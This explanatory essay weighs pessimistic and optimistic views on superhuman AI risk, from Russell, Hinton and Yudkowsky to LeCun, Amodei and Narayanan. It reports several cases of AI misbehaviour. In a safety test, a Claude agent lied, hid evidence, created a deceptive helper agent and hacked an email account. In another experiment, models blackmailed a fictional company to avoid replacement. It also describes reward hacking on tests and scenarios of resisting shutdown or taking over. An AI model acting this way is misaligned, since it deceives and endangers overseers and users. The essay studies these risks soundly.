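The value is highest, at 5.05, when a tenth of the posts are angry. But the company has programmed the software to maximize only clicks, so it sets *x* to 1 and the value falls to 1. A feed with no angry posts would have been worth 5, and a less capable program that never got beyond *x* = 0.2 would also have produced a feed worth 5. The more capable program does more damage because it is better at pursuing the wrong objective.

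Software already in use may also change its readers, since it can get more clicks from people who are more predictable. Russell thinks this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. He is right to say only "may", because both have many other causes.

A machine's objective may not get corrected when things go wrong. Companies that profit from clicks may not want to correct it, and a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would have reason to prevent the correction, for the reasons Bostrom gives. Russell therefore proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

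A robot of this kind has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. If the owner can switch the robot off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by deferring to the owner.

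The advantage disappears if the robot is certain it knows what its owner wants, and shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. The leading companies have not built their models this way, so the result gives little reassurance about the systems people use.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that investors would remove any who did so alone. On this view, better designs won't help much unless governments also change the incentives companies face.

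### Musk, Gates and Wozniak

Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that Musk made his most famous remark at MIT on October 24, 2014, in reply to a question from the audience. He guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said that "we're summoning the demon". The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quoted the rest of the remark, in which Musk compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but always fails.

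Musk's warning at MIT was a vivid way to say that people will fail to control AI, but he gave no reason to believe it. He also asked for "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, but that request got less attention. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced his concern to Bostrom's work, which contains the reasons he left out.

Gates was calmer, but in a Reddit session on January 28, 2015, quoted in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. A week earlier, he had given one reason for concern to the online magazine Backchannel, saying that strong AI might control resources and have goals that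 conflict with those of human systems. This is Bostrom's second step. Gates did not want to stop or slow the research.

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak changed his mind within months. Entis's *Steve Wozniak* reports that in March 2015 he said computers would take over, "no question", and wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or ants. The one reason he gave, according to ITPro's *Wozniak*, was that machines would think faster than people and get rid of the slow humans to run companies. This is a real argument, because competition between companies could lead to that outcome even if no machine were hostile.

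By June, Wozniak was looking forward to life as a pet of smarter machines, according to Snyder (2015) in *Apple's co-founder*. IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* quotes his new reason, that the machines would "realise they need us". He didn't explain what they would need people for. If Bostrom's first step is right, greater intelligence alone would not make the machines look after people.

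The warnings from Musk, Gates and Wozniak were not independent evidence. Gates said he agreed with Musk, Wozniak cited Musk and Hawking, and Musk had read Bostrom. Someone who has already weighed Bostrom's argument therefore learns little more about the risk from their warnings.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's warnings carry more weight as expert testimony because he helped create the technology and had expected it to turn out well. He left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that networks smarter than people would be a good thing (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

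His main argument is close to Bostrom's. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that even without a malicious user, an AI might derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. He adds that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compares human oversight to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The comparison is a little unfair, since boards of directors often use their money and legal authority to control cleverer employees. But those employees are still human and can't easily do without the company, so the boards' success doesn't show that people could control a superhuman machine.

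Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton said at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that keeping AI "submissive" would fail because it would find ways around any restraint. Hinton instead proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, explained that a baby is far less capable than its mother but gets its way because she cares about it.

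Cognitive scientists argued with Hinton over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a prediction tool, as TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) described. A prediction tool might have no instincts to shape, but the dispute matters less than it seems because a machine could reliably protect people without having feelings about them. The more serious problem is that Hinton named a desirable result without saying how to train it, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI's care for people dependable. A mother also makes decisions for her baby, so people who lived permanently under such care might survive but lose control of their future.

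By October 2026 Hinton was asking for a more ordinary safeguard. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he said companies should have to prove a frontier model safe before release, as drug makers do. He thought there might be only one or two years to prepare, and that AI development would not and should not stop, because AI is too useful in science, medicine and education. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he also backed a global body to contain AI.

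In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). If he is right, the result might be less bad than Bostrom's fast transition, because people would survive the accident and could learn from it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, warned in May 2026 that machines with "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported that Bengio blamed the race between companies. Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety and thinks that, given its evidence, it is now up to policymakers to act. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said he expected informal coordination before any treaty. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that answers questions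 about the world but has no goals of its own. This would avoid Bostrom's second step if people were content to use such a system and nobody turned it into an agent.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that everyone would die if anyone built superhuman AI with anything like present methods.

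They argue that developers grow an AI more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, but nobody chooses the resulting goals. They compare this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for having surviving offspring and produced people who use contraception and eat calorie-free sweeteners. An AI could likewise perform well in training, then pursue something quite different when it has more options. They think that for almost any goal it might have, keeping humans alive would not be the best way to achieve it.

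The analogy is imperfect because developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no aims and inspected nothing. The authors' confidence is also hard to justify. If nobody can predict what goals an AI will have, that seems like a reason to be very uncertain rather than nearly sure of extinction. They can reply that if hardly any possible goals would let people survive, not knowing the goal is a reason to expect the worst. But that assumes the possible goals are about equally likely, and training on human writing surely favors some over others.

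Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in September 2026. Current models seem friendly and often apologize for their mistakes, but in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, he argued that the part of a model that converses with people does not control the part that does the work. He compared the conversing part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely reassured the Soviets and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right, a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of what a model will do when it acts. However, he drew this from his own experience with two models, and he concedes in the title that it may not be true of future ones.

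### Christiano: high scores and real help

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. At the Hinton Lectures, he and Hinton called the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards high ratings rather than actual help.

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model can fix it, or it can write code that passes the programmer's tests and leaves the bug in place. If the programmer can't tell the difference, both answers get the same rating, and training favors whichever is easier for the model to produce. This is Russell's problem of a badly specified objective, which in this case is the rating. The problem gets worse as models improve, because they do more work that people can't check. Christiano expects better graders, including other AIs, to help for the next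 few generations of models, but he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

His example was a safety test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's Claude earlier in 2026. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

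Other experiments support the same conclusion. Owain Evans, who gave the Hinton Lectures in 2025, found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more widely. In BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, he calls this "emergent misalignment". In 2025, Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail.

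Before these experiments, the claim that an AI would deceive people to reach its goal, or resist being replaced, was based almost entirely on theory. Researchers have now seen both behaviors, but they set up the situations and caught the models. The results therefore don't show how often AIs behave this way in ordinary use, or whether a far more capable system would.

Evans's finding also gives optimists some hope, because if bad behavior spreads from one narrow task to everything else, good behavior might spread too. Goals and intelligence may be independent in principle, as Bostrom argued, but a model's traits tend to occur together, as people's do.

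### How likely, how soon and what to do

The pessimists' forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events and rest on different assumptions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several of these forecasts.

| | How likely | When | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Up to 20% risk of catastrophe | No date | Regulatory oversight |
| Russell | No figure | No date | Machines unsure of human preferences; regulation |
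| Hinton | 10–20% chance of human extinction | One or two years left to prepare | Proof of safety before release; AI that cares for people |
| Bengio | No figure | Possibly within ten years | Government action; AI without its own goals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly certain, if anyone builds it with present methods | No date | A worldwide halt, enforced by treaty |
| Christiano | About 10% chance of AI takeover | Within a year | A pause in improving training algorithms |

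Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than Hinton, who thinks development will continue and still expects humanity to have a good chance. But their figure can't be compared directly with his, because it is conditional on someone building superhuman AI. A person who thought extinction 95% likely if anyone built it, and the chance of anyone building it 20%, would put the overall risk at 19%, which is within Hinton's range.

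Christiano's forecast concerns an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He is not forecasting extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. In the first lecture, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he put the three-year risk of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

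His 10% for the coming year can fit with a coin flip over three years because he said that much of the three-year risk comes later. The 10% also allows for the possibility that developers slow down, and he put the risk at significantly more if they race ahead without precautions. A steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), and a coin flip would need about 21% a year.

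None of these estimates is based on a record of past cases, as an insurer's would be. Axios notes that researchers may say 10% just to mean that they are extremely uncertain. Even so, the figure is worrying, because few people would board an airliner if its safety chief gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Their remedies differ mostly because they disagree about what people can still achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares want the research to stop, and Hinton thinks it can't be stopped. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed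 down for safety while its methods were that easy to steal, a rival could take them and get ahead. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, admitted that few people share his view.

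## What is the case for optimism?

Optimists about superhuman AI argue that people can keep it under control, that its benefits are so large that delay costs lives, and that institutions will slow its effects enough for people to adapt. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. The arguments about benefits and institutions are in tension, because if hospitals and regulators take decades to adopt AI, most of the cures it makes possible will take decades too. Some optimists add that superhuman AI is far off, but that is no reason to expect a good result.

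### Kurzweil's answer to Hawking and Musk

On December 19, 2014, less than three weeks after Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, Time magazine published Ray Kurzweil's essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. Kurzweil, the inventor whose conversation had unsettled Bill Joy in 1998, was by then a director of engineering at Google. He recalled sitting under his desk during the civil-defense drills of the 1950s, and argued that AI would not be the first existential threat and that people had coped with the others. He took biotechnology as his model. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety guidelines for recombining DNA, and he said there had been no serious accident in the four decades since.

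He also thought AI was safer because so many people had it. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* quotes his remark that a child in Africa with a smartphone has better access to knowledge than the American president had twenty years earlier. If everyone's abilities grow as machines improve, no single machine or owner should get far enough ahead to dominate.

Humanity's record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone able to look back on it must have survived. Biologists also had an easier job, since DNA does not try to get around safety guidelines, as an AI might. Wide access to AI does protect against one person misusing it, but protects much less against a fault shared by millions of copies of the same model.

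### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that humans got their desire to dominate from evolution, and that a machine designed by engineers need not have it. The biologist who questioned Hawking on Reddit made much the same point.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the same case with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019, writing that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error" because, in his view, AI is not alive and so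 cannot want anything.

Pinker and LeCun argue well against the fear of a machine like the Terminator, but their argument is much weaker against Bostrom. He agrees with them that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, and the machine he describes is dangerous without it. Andreessen's point that AI is not alive doesn't answer Bostrom either, because a chess program is not alive and still defends its king.

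LeCun and Russell argued about this publicly on Facebook in 2019. Russell's example was a robot that resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that only an incompetent engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards and no way to add more. Russell usually compares such safeguards to tax law, where governments have been closing loopholes for thousands of years and clever people with money at stake keep finding new ones.

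LeCun has also proposed a design, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), for a machine that uses a model of the world to predict what each possible plan would lead to. It scores each prediction using a fixed set of penalties that it cannot alter, then picks the plan with the lowest total. For example, a kitchen robot holding a knife might give chopping quickly a task penalty of 2 and chopping slowly a task penalty of 5. If someone is standing close by, a safety term adds 100 to the fast plan and nothing to the slow one. The totals are then 102 and 5, so the robot chops slowly. Today's chatbots have no comparable check, since their training only makes bad behavior less likely.

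The safety term protects people only from harms that the robot predicts and the term measures. If the robot doesn't predict that a child will run into the kitchen, the fast plan still has a cost of 2. A better planner would also be better at finding plans that score well but still do harm, as Russell's example of the social media feed showed. LeCun's answer is that engineers will fix such faults as they appear, as they did with jet engines, which nobody could have proved safe in advance. Most technology became safe this way, and the approach works as long as people survive the faults and the machine doesn't prevent the repairs. Pessimists doubt that these conditions will hold.

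### "AI is easy to control"

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their optimism on how developers train neural networks. In their November 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called "a tail risk worth considering".

Belrose and Pope mainly compared a neural network to a brain. Developers can read and change every number in a network, copy it, run it through thousands of invented situations and wipe its memory between them. No parent or employer has anything like this power over a person. Training also adjusts each number directly in whatever direction improves the model's score, which leaves little room for a hidden agenda that doesn't help the score. Parents and evolution have far cruder tools, yet most people grow up caring about their families. Human values also appear throughout the text that models learn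 from, and even small children pick these values up. Belrose and Pope therefore expected a model to absorb them before it became clever enough to deceive anyone.

Pope had already attacked one of the pessimists' favorite scenarios, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields but its good behavior does not. Pessimists often point to human evolution, which took a long time to produce stone tools and then very little time to produce spacecraft. Pope replied that the leap came from culture. Before language, almost everything an animal learned died with it, because genes cannot store it. Once people could pass on what they knew, progress sped up sharply. Pope argued that AI training has no similar barrier to remove, so human history gives no reason to expect a similar leap. Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of research into the danger, gave Pope's essay a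 $50,000 first prize in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Belrose and Pope in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was much more pessimistic about extinction but praised them for engaging seriously. A reader who commented on his post may have found the real disagreement. The reader was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about much smarter AI, and couldn't tell which kind the essay was about.

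Even the weaker systems have problems. Developers can read every number in a network, but they understand only some of them. Training also can't separate two goals that always earn the same score, such as pleasing people and getting them to press a thumbs-up button. Optimists can answer that developers should invent situations in which the two goals call for different actions, and train on those. This works as long as people can think of the situations and judge the results.

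By late 2026, "easy" looked like the wrong word for controlling AI, because the Claude agent in the UK safety test had lied even though its developer could read every number in the model. But Belrose and Pope were right that current models usually do what people ask, which few pessimists predicted in 2014.

### "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives"

In July 2017, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was answering questions on a live broadcast when a viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk said AI was his greatest fear. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) reports that Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" and said that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick.

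Musk replied on Twitter two days later that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg published a post about AI in healthcare and driving, which also mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading conference. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) took this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject perfectly well. Musk had recently told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". His example was an investment fund's AI that buys shares in arms makers, bets against consumer companies and then starts a war.

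The two men were mostly talking about different kinds of AI. A law that delayed superhuman AI need not stop anyone from improving car software. Zuckerberg's argument has become stronger since, because the same general models that worry the pessimists now also help doctors and scientists, and a limit on training them would slow that work too.

Andreessen told a podcast that he had written his June essay because of a "hysterical freakout" in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). An earlier article by Shin (2023) described his promised future of shared wealth and enormous productivity. That October, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing such preventable deaths was a form of murder. He said AI could fix causes of death ranging from car crashes to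 pandemics. In response to the worry that only the owners will benefit, he cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture about 2% of the value of what they invent.

When Andreessen calls slowing AI down murder, he assumes that the AI would have been safe. If there is a real chance that it would kill people, releasing it early can also lead to deaths, and he didn't try to work out whether delay or early release would lead to more.

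### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, gives the most detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

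Amodei does not expect AI to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws limit what anyone may do to patients. So he asks how much extra intelligence would help with each kind of work. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Small groups of unusually able people tend to make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talent would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, so that five to ten years would bring the progress he would otherwise expect in 50 to 100.

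The results he lists include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Critics can object that much of research is waiting, which AI may not shorten. Suppose a drug project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI makes only the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is less than twice as fast. Amodei answers that most discoveries don't depend on each other, so a million researchers could run a huge number of projects at once. Each would still take a while, but many more would finish every year. He also thinks better drugs would need shorter trials, because trials are so large mainly to detect small effects. The number of patients needed falls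 with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about one twenty-fifth as many. His best evidence is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

This reply is plausible for cancer but less so for aging, where testing even a perfect drug might take decades. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable early signs of aging to measure instead, and admits that nobody has found them yet.

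Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 a person, up to China's present level in five to ten years. Only the ten-year figure works, since ten years at 20% multiplies income by 6.2, to about $12,400, which is close to China's. Five years gives only about $5,000, and population growth would lower both figures. No large region has grown so fast for so long. The best precedent he offers is the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies kept up in the late twentieth century.

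Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects the change to feel much more ordinary. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". He relies on a version of Good's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and robots eventually build more robots. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get rich quickly enough to afford policies nobody could consider before. This is more of a hope than an argument, since a country that can afford to share its wealth may still choose not to.

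### How many lives would a delay cost?

None of these optimists set the lives lost to delay against the risk of extinction, but a rough version is easy. The numbers here are illustrative. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. Let *s* be the share of those deaths that superhuman AI would prevent, and let *d* be the amount by which a year's delay lowers the chance that it kills everyone. The delay costs 60 million × *s* lives and saves, on average, 8 billion × *d*. The two are equal when

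*d* = 0.0075 × *s*.

If AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year saves lives overall only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if the calculation also includes people not yet born.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even cut in risk, counting only people alive now | Break-even cut in risk, counting 72 billion future people as well |
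|---|---|---|
| All 60 million | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Half, or 30 million | 0.375 points | 0.0375 points |
| Road deaths only, or 1.2 million | 0.015 points | 0.0015 points |

A slow rollout alone doesn't lower the threshold. If cures spread gradually, a year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year, so the total loss is still the number of deaths the cures would eventually prevent each year.

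The result depends most on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the risk is 1%, as Belrose and Pope estimate, a year's delay would have to remove three-quarters of it to justify the loss of 60 million lives. If the risk is 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range, the delay would have to remove only a twentieth. The argument for speed therefore depends largely on the argument that people can control AI.

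Given this calculation, it also seems better to ask how long to wait than whether to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 15% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 1.5 percentage points, the seventh by 0.80 and the eighth by 0.72. If AI would prevent every death and only people alive now count, the best choice is to wait seven years and then go ahead.

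A delay could also achieve nothing if nobody uses the time well, or make things worse if careful developers stop and careless ones don't. It would leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe AI might prevent. Optimists can fairly object that the 60 million deaths are real while *d* is a guess, but *s* is also a guess, and Andreessen's argument works only if *s* is large.

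Future people matter even more if there could be very many of them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered all the people who might live if humanity spread through space, and argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it shows why philosophers who start from the same facts as Andreessen can reach the opposite view.

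### Institutions as brakes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that both the hopes and the fears are too dramatic. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship in their field, gives an example. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model does little to help a law firm retrain its staff or a court change its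 rules.

This bears directly on Good's intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, a bank's AI that became ten times smarter overnight still couldn't approve a loan without the bank's permission. They expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the future of work as "everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

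They therefore oppose drastic measures against superhuman AI, because they think such measures would do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover from them whatever their cause, partly because social effects are so hard to foresee. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the AI of 2026 with what they call eerie accuracy, but he admits he got its effects on society wrong.

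In November 2026 they returned to the subject with a new co-author in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They criticize AI executives for ignoring bottlenecks, giving Amodei's compressed century as an example, and defenders of the status quo for treating bottlenecks as the end of the discussion. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, the three researchers want to know how to make trials faster. They think some of the industry's harshest critics also ignore bottlenecks, because those critics see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

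If they are right about medicine, delaying better AI by a year would cause few deaths, because drugs would have been waiting for trials that year anyway. Governments could use the time to shorten the wait.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. This is a good point, because electricity also spread slowly, but AI differs from it in important ways. For example, an AI system might try to persuade people not to turn it off.

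A more worrying reply is that AI may do harm before it is widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub did so during a safety test. Many of the outside limits they rely on are people, whom a capable machine could deceive or, as Good suggested in 1970, pay well. They can answer that this is a reason for the better security and additional checks they recommend. That seems right for machines about as capable as people. They admit that they don't know what comes after that, but they see no need to plan for it because they reject the idea of a sudden leap. Their argument is therefore least reassuring about machines that surpass people, the case Bostrom fears most.

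Adoption may also be less likely to stay slow than it seems. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks life has stayed so normal mostly because people don't yet know what the tools can do. If so, some of the change has only been delayed, and could come quickly once people, or AI agents working for them, figure that out.

### Great hope and great fear

Several of these optimists also fear AI's risks. Amodei writes that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks are. He spends more time on the risks because he thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, while people can still do a lot to change the risks. His essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", so its predictions give little indication of how likely that world is. He doesn't expect AI to inherently favor peace or democracy, because it could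 help a dictator with propaganda and surveillance.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is much darker. In it, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and says it is deeply unclear whether humanity is mature enough to handle it. By autumn 2026, he was calling for a slowdown.

Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he still put solving alignment first in his plan, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Kurzweil told readers not to be afraid, but in the same essay he called technology a double-edged sword.

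It is consistent to feel both hope and fear about AI. An AI able to do a century of biology in a decade would also be very useful to someone designing a plague, and a person who sees an 85% chance that AI goes wonderfully and a 15% chance that it kills everyone has good reason for both feelings. They conflict only when someone has to decide how fast to develop AI.

### The predictions so far

Optimists have predicted AI's capabilities well. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, The Decoder reported, and in November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Altman was also right that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, though he said so halfway through the year. He was less definite about robots,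 saying only that ones able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. By December 2026 the best models could prove unsolved theorems and finish long software tasks on their own, which met part of his definition. The definition also requires them to outdo the most capable humans at everything people can do on a computer, and they did not. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

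His medical predictions are not due yet. They cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so even if it arrived tomorrow, nobody could call him wrong about cancer before the end of 2031. It is also too early to judge the forecast by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Christiano now gives one-in-three odds of superintelligence within a year, which makes Kurzweil's 2029 forecast look almost cautious. According to the same Fortune article, Altman said in July 2026 that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

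Zuckerberg's promise of safer cars has come true, and the outcome supports both him and his critics. Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and complain that people resist them anyway. People have died because that resistance delayed the cars, but fear of superhuman AI had very little to do with the delay.

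## Did AI researchers agree with the famous commentators?

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers took the danger of superhuman AI seriously but did not think it urgent. Between 2014 and 2018, several well-known people in the field called the fear premature because they thought such machines were many decades or even centuries away. In a large 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, lower than Hinton's 10% to 20%. AI has since improved faster than many researchers expected, and more of the people who build it have begun to warn about its dangers.

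### Overpopulation on Mars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied to the warnings in November 2014 with *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub. He complained about speculation from people "who are in tech but not AI" and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were confusing one real advance with intelligence as a whole. Deep learning let a machine recognize a cat in a picture, but the machine didn't know that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and it didn't want anything. A Roomba circles a dirty patch of floor until the patch is clean, but it doesn't know that people exist. Brooks thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years.

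A few months later, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most famous comparison when he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he thought evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and added, "I don't know how to productively work on that." In a written answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he pointed out that people hadn't landed on Mars yet. He wasn't against other people studying the problem. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't mind if they formed committees, as long as he didn't have to join one.

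Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had a different objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) notes that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quotes Etzioni's view that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very clever and still do only what people ask of it. Pinker and LeCun made similar arguments.

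Musk's speech to American governors in July 2017 drew more replies, which Scharping (2017) collected for Discover magazine in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Etzioni called Musk's fear a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, asked for a wider range of people to take part in developing AI and didn't discuss extinction. Raja Chatila, who chaired an engineers' initiative on AI ethics, was more worried that companies would put growth ahead of society. The writer Martin Ford thought Musk's concern was legitimate but probably at least 30 to 50 years early.

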